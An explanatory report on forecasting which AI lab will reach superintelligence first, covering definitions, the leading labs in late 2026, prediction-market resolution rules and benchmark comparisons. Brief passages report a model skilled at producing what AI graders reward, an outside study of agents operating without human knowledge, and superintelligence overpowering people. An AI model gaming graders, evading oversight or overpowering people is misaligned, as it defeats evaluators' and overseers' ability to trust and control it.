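# Forecasting which AI lab will reach superintelligence first

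## What is being predicted and which companies are in the running

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of companies are trying, and commentators, forecasters and investors often name the one they expect to succeed first. The date matters to such a forecast only if it changes the order in which companies get there. If ASI is a year away, the winner is almost certainly a company that already trains some of the world's best models. If it is ten years away, an unknown startup would have time to catch up. Informed people defend both horizons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of recent progress implies ASI within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a range of one to ten years, according to CBS News'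 *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

### The terms

In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" of ever better successors. Modern definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the AI must be. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines it as a system that beats the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, requires AI that outperforms all humans "significantly". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News an example that would certainly count: a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight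 billion people together. A forecaster who uses Tegmark's example is predicting a later event than one who uses the magazine's definition, and possibly a different winner.

An AI can outperform humans at some tasks without being superintelligent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player, but it could only play Go. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. That requires much broader ability than playing Go, but it still covers only part of cognitive work.

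Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, is a lower bar than ASI. Most forecasting questions ask about AGI instead of ASI, and people disagree over whether it has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says current models still lack the ability to keep learning as they work. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

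In this field, a lab is an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models, whether an independent company or a division of a larger one. The frontier is the level of the most capable models in existence, including those that no customer can use. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, outside evaluators who examined Anthropic's test scores in the autumn of 2026 found three internal models better than any the public had seen. OpenAI has also published a score for an unreleased model that beats everything it sells.

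A lead is the number of months a rival would need to match the leading lab's current capability. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, gave a rough example on November 10, 2026, when he predicted that the future Grok 5 "should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* noted that Musk offered no independent test results to support this. Even if Musk was right, Anthropic's actual lead was longer, because it had released a stronger model the day before.

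Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Engineers delegate coding and experiments to a model, which helps them build the next model sooner, and that model takes over more of the work. Some writers use the term only for a loop that runs without people, while others include its early, supervised stages. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but found that AI could not yet make highly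 significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord used the published test scores and estimated a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. METR examined only one company, so its estimate does not show how the labs compare. The speed-up matters to a forecast of who comes first because a lab that gets the loop running early might pull away from the rest.

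### The candidates as of December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its leading model is Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9 together with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model; Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that apply for access can use Mythos.

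OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's backers valued it at $1.25 trillion in its last funding round and that it plans to list its shares in 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra, its leading model, came out on November 17.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI division, funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 models that Google launched within nine days in November. Rivals compare their own models with the most expensive of the three, Gemini 4 Carbon.

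Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, funds its AI work from its own business. Alexandr Wang leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's top model, Muse Wonder Full, dates from October 2026, and the company trained it at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, as Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reported.

Musk founded xAI, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The AI arm is now called SpaceXSI, though the press still uses older names. Its best released model is Grok 4.7, which launched in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The successor, Grok 4.8, still had no official release date in early December (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). SpaceX also leases computing power to its competitor Anthropic (Teslarati, 2026, *Grok Bot users hit with weekly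 limits early*).

Forecasters often treat the Chinese labs as a group. Alibaba, an internet company, released Qwen4-Max in November. Moonshot AI's newest Kimi model is K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek, which a hedge fund set up in 2023, offers V4.1 Flash. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi also train models. On the site Arena, users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the last week of November, the best Chinese model there ranked 22nd overall and ninth at building web pages, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

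A neolab is a recent, heavily funded startup, usually built around a famous researcher, that aims to develop AGI outside the established labs. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs, founded over two years, that had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had put anything on sale. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion, part of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it has no flagship model to compare with the others. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, does have models, and its Inkling 2 Small ranked 28th on Arena's web-page list.

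The last candidate is a government project, which does not exist yet. A government could fund its own programme, or take over or merge private labs once it saw ASI as a matter of national security. In November 2024, an advisory commission to the US Congress proposed a similar project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Taxpayers would own the result. If the government took over an existing lab and used its scientists and computers, it would be unclear whom to credit.

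### Who makes these forecasts, and for what use

Investors have the most obvious motive for comparing labs. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI business, compares Anthropic with OpenAI because readers keep asking. Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.7% after the company launched Muse Wonder, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. This suggests that shareholders care about a lab's place in the field, though they can profit long before anyone builds ASI.

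The forecast matters to researchers deciding where to work. Anyone who wants a say in how ASI turns out has a reason to join the lab most likely to build it, though researchers who think nobody should build it have a reason to leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence.

Policymakers need to know which companies their rules would have to bind. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on ASI after Wang wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving. An American pause would bind Anthropic and Meta but not Alibaba, so its effect depends heavily on how likely a Chinese lab is to come first. People who study safety practices also need to know which labs are in the running. METR spent 11 weeks at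 Anthropic, and such scarce expert time does the most good at labs with a real chance of building superintelligence.

### Four questions that people confuse

"Who will win the AI race?" is a common headline, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that no lab has defined what winning would mean. The headline could mean at least four things: which lab leads now, which will earn the most, which will reach AGI first, or which will reach superintelligence first.

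Even which lab leads today depends on the measure. In late November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models tied at about 174 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Parekh. Arena's voters ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1502. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at its most expensive setting, but tied at 62 points one setting lower.

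Revenue does not depend only on model quality. In late November, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion, although the two were tied on Epoch AI's index. A company with cheap models and a billion existing users could earn more than either without having the best model.

Anyone who accepts Brockman's view of GPT-6 Astra can regard the AGI race as over, with OpenAI the winner, but the race to ASI is still open. A lab that reaches AGI still has to decide how much of its computing power to use for serving customers and how much for building the next model, and the labs differ on this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on all labs, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement, according to a post by Wang that ETV Bharat reproduced. If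 only Meta did this, it could match its rivals at AGI but reach ASI after them.

So one person can give four different answers, each open to dispute, without contradiction. For example, a forecaster might name Anthropic as today's leader because Fable 5.2 has the top score from Artificial Analysis, and expect Google to earn the most because it can put AI into products that people already use. The same forecaster might credit OpenAI with AGI because Brockman's argument seems sound, but name Safe Superintelligence for ASI, believing that present methods will stall near the human level and that a small group will find the missing idea. Evidence about one question therefore needs an extra argument before it counts for another, so a revenue figure or a place on Arena's list is not enough to forecast who will reach ASI.

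### A pick and its probability

A forecaster gives each lab a probability of reaching superintelligence first, and the pick is the lab with the highest probability. Suppose a forecaster gives Lab A 35%, Lab B 25% and Lab C 20%, and spreads the remaining 20% over everyone else. Lab A is the pick, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that it will not be first. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect picks like this to be wrong about two times in three, but any other choice would be wrong more often. The 35% is also well above the 12.5% that each lab would get from an even split among eight candidates.

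A forecast that names only the most likely lab leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks each lab is to be first. If one forecaster gives Lab A 34% and Lab B 31%, and another reverses those figures, they pick different labs but nearly agree. A third who gives Lab A 80% makes the same pick as the first but holds a very different view. A safety evaluator might reasonably concentrate on Lab A if its probability is 80%, but at 34% it would be reckless to ignore Lab B.

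Grouping labs can change the ranking. If the Chinese labs together have an 18% chance of being first and the strongest of them has 7%, a Chinese lab is more likely to be first than an American company with a 15% chance, even though that company ranks above every individual Chinese lab. The probabilities also need to account for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, which many forecasters leave out. If Lab A has a 35% chance of being first assuming that someone succeeds, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 80%, Lab A's overall chance is 28% (0.35 × 0.80).

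## Defining "first" so that a forecast can be settled

Suppose Lab A finishes a superintelligent system in March and keeps it inside the company. Lab B finishes one in May and publishes convincing evidence in June. Lab C had already claimed superintelligence in a February press release, but its system turned out to be much weaker. Lab A was the first to build superintelligence, Lab B the first to reveal it, and Lab C the first to announce it. Whether a forecast of Lab A was right depends on the question's resolution criteria, the written rules for judging which answer is correct. Existing questions use all three meanings of "first", though nearly all ask about AGI rather than superintelligence.

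### Four questions and their rules

Metaculus is a site where people submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and its staff settle the questions. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on August 7, 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. The 50-year window favours late starters, including companies that do not exist yet. The question is about who develops AGI, so on a plain reading a lab that did so secretly would count. Alphabet is one of the answers, so Google's parent company would get the credit whichever of its divisions developed AGI.

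The word "AGI" still needs a test. An older Metaculus question, on when the first general AI will arrive, sets a concrete one. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose it while exchanging text, images and audio, according to the criteria repeated in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. It must also assemble a scale model car, according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and score highly on set exams in academic subjects and programming. The car requirement favours labs that work on robots, such as Google DeepMind. A lab that builds only software could produce a system that excels at science and still fail. The test may be too easy in other respects. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* mostly expect that the system which passes will not deserve the name AGI.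 It raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities on its own, might pass.

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, and the person who writes a question normally settles it. In Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner is the first lab to show publicly that it has achieved AGI, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. The AI must match professionals who earn up to the median pay for their job, in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it doesn't need a body. If AI researchers widely agree that AGI has arrived, their view overrides the jobs test. These rules favor a lab that publishes its results and whose models do ordinary office work well.

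The question's second rule may matter more. If nobody has achieved AGI by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress towards it. Someone who doubts AGI will come that soon is therefore mostly forecasting which lab will lead at the end of 2029. That favours today's leaders over a neolab with a promising idea and no product.

Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* did not require the winner to have reached AGI. Its author promised to choose the winner subjectively, based on the models they could use, and to count other models only if there was another reliable way to gauge their ability. Under this rule, a lab that holds back its best work, or limits it to approved organisations as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2, can lose to a rival that releases weaker technology to everyone. The author mainly had chatbots in mind but allowed for an AI assistant that seemed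 closer to AGI.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on events for real money, runs a market on when any company will announce AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the market, gives the rules. The company must officially state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. The company's own statement or a report from one of about twenty news organisations can settle the market, and nobody has to test the system. The market does not name a winner, but if the same rule were used to decide which lab was first, it would favour the lab most willing to make the claim.

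### What an announcement proves

Kalshi's separate market on OpenAI has a title that doesn't match its payout rule. The title is "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", but the market pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the only source, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the American derivatives regulator, lists the contract under a name closer to the rule, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

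It can be hard to tell even whether a company has claimed to have reached AGI. OpenAI's slogan for GPT-6 Astra, "Welcome to the AGI era", contains none of the verbs required by Kalshi's rule for any company, and Brockman's personal belief is arguably not an official announcement under that rule. Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, accepts an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company", as quoted in ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. As company president, Brockman fits that wording better. The two exchanges also leave the decision to different people. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it, and holders of a digital token vote on disputes.

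Labs have reasons to claim AGI, or to avoid claiming it, that have little to do with their technology. A claim attracts customers and investors, but also regulators. In early 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which gave the two companies opposite interests in whether OpenAI declared it. Metaculus resolved its question on whether a major lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI as "No". The favourite can also depend on how a question is worded. The Information reported that the two big real-money exchanges had markets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI, while Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets on who would develop AGI first.

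Settling which lab was first is even harder when each lab uses its own definition. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* has separate questions on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind will announce AGI before 2027, and an AI writes the rules and settles the bets. OpenAI's definition is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. For Anthropic, the AI suggested high levels on its "Autonomous Scaling Levels", but these are actually called AI Safety Levels, and they set safety precautions for dangerous capabilities rather than define AGI. Comparing the labs' announcement dates under these rules would partly measure whose definition is easiest to meet.

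### Hard cases

Secrecy causes the most trouble, because outsiders may learn the true order only years later. Metaculus user uganda asked how much earlier than the public reveal historians will date the first AGI, in *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. The median answer of 60 forecasters was about 1,207 hours, or 50 days. They put a quarter of the probability above 5,321 hours (over seven months) and about 17% above 10,000 hours (nearly 14 months). A rival could easily overtake the leader in that time. Some question writers deliberately ignore hidden systems. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to*, for example, counts only an AI that everyone in at least three countries can use. That rule makes the question easy to settle, but it tests who released AGI first. It would exclude a lab that used its AGI only for its own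 research, and such a lab is one of the most likely to reach superintelligence first.

Asking what a lab privately believes does little to make a forecast easier to settle. A rumour on Twitter prompted the Manifold question *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI*, about whether some lab had believed before October 2023 that it had AGI internally. One trader bet on yes because some people already considered GPT models to be AGI. By that reading, one employee's belief might have been enough to resolve the question to yes.

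When two labs finish within weeks of each other, the evidence may be too coarse to show which was first. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026, while METR needed 11 weeks to study one company. Some questions settle ties with arbitrary rules. The market described in Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI Agent at the end of September* took its winner from a leaderboard. If two models shared a rank, the one higher on the page won, and any remaining tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. These rules always produce a winner, but alphabetical order has no bearing on which company built the better model. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* has a worse problem. It resolves YES if either country announces AGI, and also if both do so on the same day, so a YES would not show which was first. It also counts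 claims that scientists later reject.

If two labs merge, the winner can depend on the question's rules. Suppose Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers then built AGI. Under the rules of Manifold's question on the first reveal, which use this example, Anthropic would win because it led the research, even though Meta paid. If neither partner clearly led, the win would go to whichever is higher in the list of answers, where OpenAI and Microsoft share the top spot. Under the rules of Manifold's 2025 leadership question, Meta would win as the buyer, and a merger without a buyer would be split in proportion to the two companies' valuations. Traders on that question had a real case to consider in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft offered him a job and most of the staff threatened to follow. One trader concluded that Microsoft was about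 to become the obvious leader, but Altman was back at OpenAI within days. Crediting the lab that led the research makes sense for a forecast about who built the AI, but investors would find it more useful to credit the owner.

A government could take over a lab by force, which would make it hard to decide who was first. Manifold's reveal question credits a government for work at institutes that it leads, but not for work that it pays a private company to do. Neither clause clearly covers a lab that the government has seized and still runs with the same scientists. Kalshi's market would never pay out on a purely governmental AGI, because only a company can make the announcement. The possibility of a government project is serious enough that *Reflections on the state of the race to superintelligence* ranks a hypothetical American one, "The Project", fifth among its candidates. Forecasters have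 been predicting when such a project might launch since Anthony (2020) posted *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* on Metaculus. But knowing the launch date would not settle whether the project would absorb the leading lab, compete with it or only fund it. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) has separate answers for governments and for-profit companies, so a seized lab is just as hard to classify there.

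Labs also build on one another's models. A startup can put a rival's model in a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools, check its work and try again. It can also download a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces) and train it further. As of April 2026, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a question about a reasoning test, tentatively excluded other companies' scaffolds around existing models, though no final decision had been made. Excluding them makes sense for comparing models, but in a superintelligence forecast it could lead to the absurd result that no one has won even though a superintelligent system exists.

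Finally, labs may never reach superintelligence. Under the "most progress" rule, or on a question about who leads on a given date, a lab would still win without having built anything superintelligent. The list of possible answers therefore needs to include "nobody".

### From AGI to superintelligence

Question writers prefer to ask about AGI partly because it should come sooner than superintelligence. Traders do not want to lock up money for decades, and forecasters want to find out whether they were right. AGI is also easier to measure. An evaluator can compare an AI with a median software developer because there are millions of developers, but no superintelligence exists to compare a candidate with. The best experts may also struggle to judge an AI's work once it exceeds what they can do.

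The few questions about superintelligence show how hard it is to define a result that can be settled. Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* leaves the decision to its author, who will apply the "I know it when I see it" standard that an American judge once used for obscenity. One reader objected that the author would be dead by then and unable to decide. Another Manifold market uses monthly polls to measure the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Manifold defines neither term for the voters. The period begins in the first month when more respondents answer yes than no to whether AGI has arrived. These polls measure opinion, which can lag behind the technology or run ahead of it.

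To predict superintelligence from an AGI question, a forecaster has to assume that the first lab to reach AGI will also be the first to reach superintelligence. This is most plausible if the gap between the two is short, because rivals would have little time to catch up. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast take-off as superintelligence, then major disruption, within six months of the first AGI. Metaculus forecasters expect a longer gap. In casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the median forecast for the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 32.6 months in October 2025. According to Metaculus, it was 28.1 months in 2026, with the middle half of the probability between 8 months and almost ten years. A gap of two years or more could outlast any lead a lab has when it reaches AGI.

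The AGI in question must also come before superintelligence, which is not certain. In the same 2026 list, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027, and adding 28.1 months puts superintelligence in January 2030. The median for the stricter "general AI", which requires assembling a model car, was November 2030. Medians from separate questions do not add up exactly, and different people answered them, but the figures suggest that superintelligence could arrive before an AI passes Metaculus's strict test for AGI. In that case, the winner of the AGI question would be weak evidence of who reached superintelligence first.

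Lastly, some lab has to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. In an earlier reading, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) gave about a 12% chance that the gap between the two would be more than 50 years.

A forecaster can replace the assumption with explicit probabilities. For each lab that might reach AGI first, multiply the chance that it does by the chance that Lab X then reaches superintelligence first, and add up the results:

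P(X first to ASI) = Σ P(lab *i* first to AGI) × P(X first to ASI, given that lab *i* was first to AGI)

The numbers in this table are invented and are conditional on somebody building AGI. Lab A is slightly ahead today but uses most of its computers to serve customers, while Lab B uses most of its computers for research.

| First to AGI | Chance | Then A first to ASI | Then B first to ASI | Then another lab | Then nobody |
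|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 45% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Lab B | 30% | 15% | 70% | 5% | 10% |
| Another lab | 25% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |

Lab A's chance of being first to superintelligence is 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 32%. Lab B's is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 42%. The other labs together have a 16% chance, and there is a 10% chance that nobody succeeds. So Lab A is the most likely to reach AGI first, but Lab B is the most likely to reach superintelligence first, even though whichever of the two reaches AGI first would then be the favourite to reach superintelligence first.

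Now suppose the second race is so short that the AGI winner always reaches superintelligence first too, except in the 10% of cases where no lab reaches it. Lab A then has a 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5% chance and Lab B has 27%. A forecaster who is unsure which scenario is right can weight each by its probability. With these numbers, Lab A becomes the most likely winner once the short race has a probability above about 43%, so the forecast depends partly on beliefs about timing.

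### A model question for superintelligence

No wording can satisfy everyone, but the following one gives a definite answer in each of the hard cases. The thresholds are illustrative.

*Which organisation will be the first to build artificial superintelligence by December 31, 2050?*

1. The answers are each major lab by name, including the Chinese labs separately, plus "another company", "a government", "another organisation" and "nobody".
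2. A system qualifies if it outperforms the best human experts in at least 95 of 100 fields of cognitive work. A panel publishes the list of fields in advance. Experts in each field set new tasks and compare the results without knowing who produced them. Where they cannot judge the work directly, they use tasks with checkable outcomes, such as proofs and predictions.
3. The panel has nine members who neither work for a candidate nor own shares in one. Six votes decide, and the remaining members replace anyone who leaves.
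4. The date that counts is the day the system first had the required ability, whether or not its developer released or announced it. Outside evaluators must examine the system or its records. After the first system qualifies, the panel waits 12 months for evidence of an earlier one.
5. If the panel cannot establish that one system came more than 30 days before another, their developers share the win equally.
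6. After a merger or purchase, the win goes to the organisation whose researchers led the project, under the name it had before the deal. If neither side led, they share it.
7. A government wins if its officials decided what to train and controlled the computers for most of the year before the system qualified. Money and regulation alone are not enough.
8. If one organisation trained a model and another added only a scaffold, the model's developer wins. If the second organisation changed the weights, and the original model fails the test with the same scaffold, the second organisation wins. If an AI did the research, the organisation that ran it wins.
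9. If no system qualifies by the deadline, the answer is "nobody". The panel has until the end of 2051 to examine late evidence, and there is no prize for most progress.

Some of these choices are debatable. Rule 8 could give full credit to a startup that spent a tiny fraction of the original developer's budget, which is fair only if the last step was the hard one. Judging by the forecasts on uganda's question, the 12-month wait in rule 4 would catch most hidden systems but not all. Rule 3 needs nine people to vote. If superintelligence kills or overpowers them, nobody will settle the question, so forecasters will not be scored in the cases that worry them most.

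In the example of the three labs, Lab C's press release does not count. Lab B's system qualifies once the panel has tested it. Lab A then has 12 months to prove that its own system was ready in March, and if it chooses to keep its secret instead, Lab B counts as first.

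## Judging where each lab stands today

A forecast of which lab will build superintelligence first starts from how the labs compare now. Public test scores are easy to find, but labs keep most other evidence confidential, including how good their unreleased models are. Outsiders know more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about the rest because both published unusually detailed figures on their progress in autumn 2026.

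### Model quality

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a different mix of tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Epoch's index.

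Both indexes can be right, because models have different strengths. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores from the launch of Fable 5.2. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, Anthropic's Fable scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9%, ahead of Fable at 51.4% and Astra at 41.4%. Whether an index put Anthropic or Google first would depend on which of these skills it weighted most. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra.

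Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index from different tests. Readers discussing *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong noted that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's version and 155 on Epoch's. A difference of that size could easily decide which of two closely matched labs ranks higher.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use on each question. Fable 5.2, for example, loses its lead on the Artificial Analysis index when it runs one setting below its maximum. In OpenAI's launch charts, its new models reach a given score far more cheaply than Anthropic's, as Mowshowitz noted, though OpenAI chose which charts to publish. A lab that runs thousands of copies of its model for research will care about cost as well as the top score.

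Rankings change quickly. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup Z.ai and, in seventh place, Google. About two months later, Google briefly led. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Leading today is therefore weak evidence that a lab will lead in a year. If a lab stays near the top through many changes of leader, that is better evidence that it knows how to build frontier models.

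Model quality matters for reaching superintelligence because each lab uses its best models to help build the next ones. But tests mostly use well-specified tasks, and a superintelligence would also have to handle vague ones. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which could inflate its scores on AI-graded tests.

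Popularity can hide gaps in ability too. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on Arena, 1,503 to 1,464. But the American and British governments jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cybersecurity tasks.

### Unreleased models

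The indexes leave out unreleased models, which are probably the best guide to which lab is ahead. Mathematics is one of the few areas where outsiders can judge these models, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics results from an unreleased model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but that groundbreaking results began only when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next small piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Parekh read approximate scores from OpenAI's chart of 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2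 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model.

These figures give a rough idea of how far OpenAI's private models are ahead of its public ones. When the mathematics results appeared, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-6 Astra, with a log-perplexity of 0.78. About six weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.76. Within days it disclosed a private model at 0.73, which is 0.03 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, a larger gap than the 0.02 between the two public models. Models with the same score can differ in skill, because log-perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reasoning step by step.

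The three unreleased Anthropic models whose scores METR saw date from July, from August or September, and from September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that these scores rule out an argument one could make from the public models alone, that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate of progress. The scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

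The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Anthropic too can get results that people had not managed unaided. However, a proof sets only a minimum for a model's ability. It does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or how much a person helped. Mathematics also suits current AI unusually well, because a computer can check an answer and the model can keep trying. The results put OpenAI and Anthropic in the same class but do not show which is ahead. A lab that keeps its discoveries to itself will also look weaker than it is.

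Pachocki wants all labs to publish log-perplexity, which might eventually allow a fair comparison. For now, each lab uses its own test data, and OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict the company's internal code. Microsoft's AI chief also says the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The measure can even miss progress within a single lab. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet its models improved greatly in that time by learning to reason. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method.

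METR, an outside group, got access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk study it published in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR was studying whether AI agents might operate without human knowledge and did not set out to rank the companies. The study did not cover SpaceX or any Chinese lab, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI have since trained better models.

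### Computing power

A lab's computing capacity limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run. This capacity is usually measured in gigawatts of electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. The article discusses an OpenAI memo that gives OpenAI's target as 30 gigawatts by 2030 and Anthropic's as seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI concluded that its lead was widening, but the targets are for different years and the figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor.

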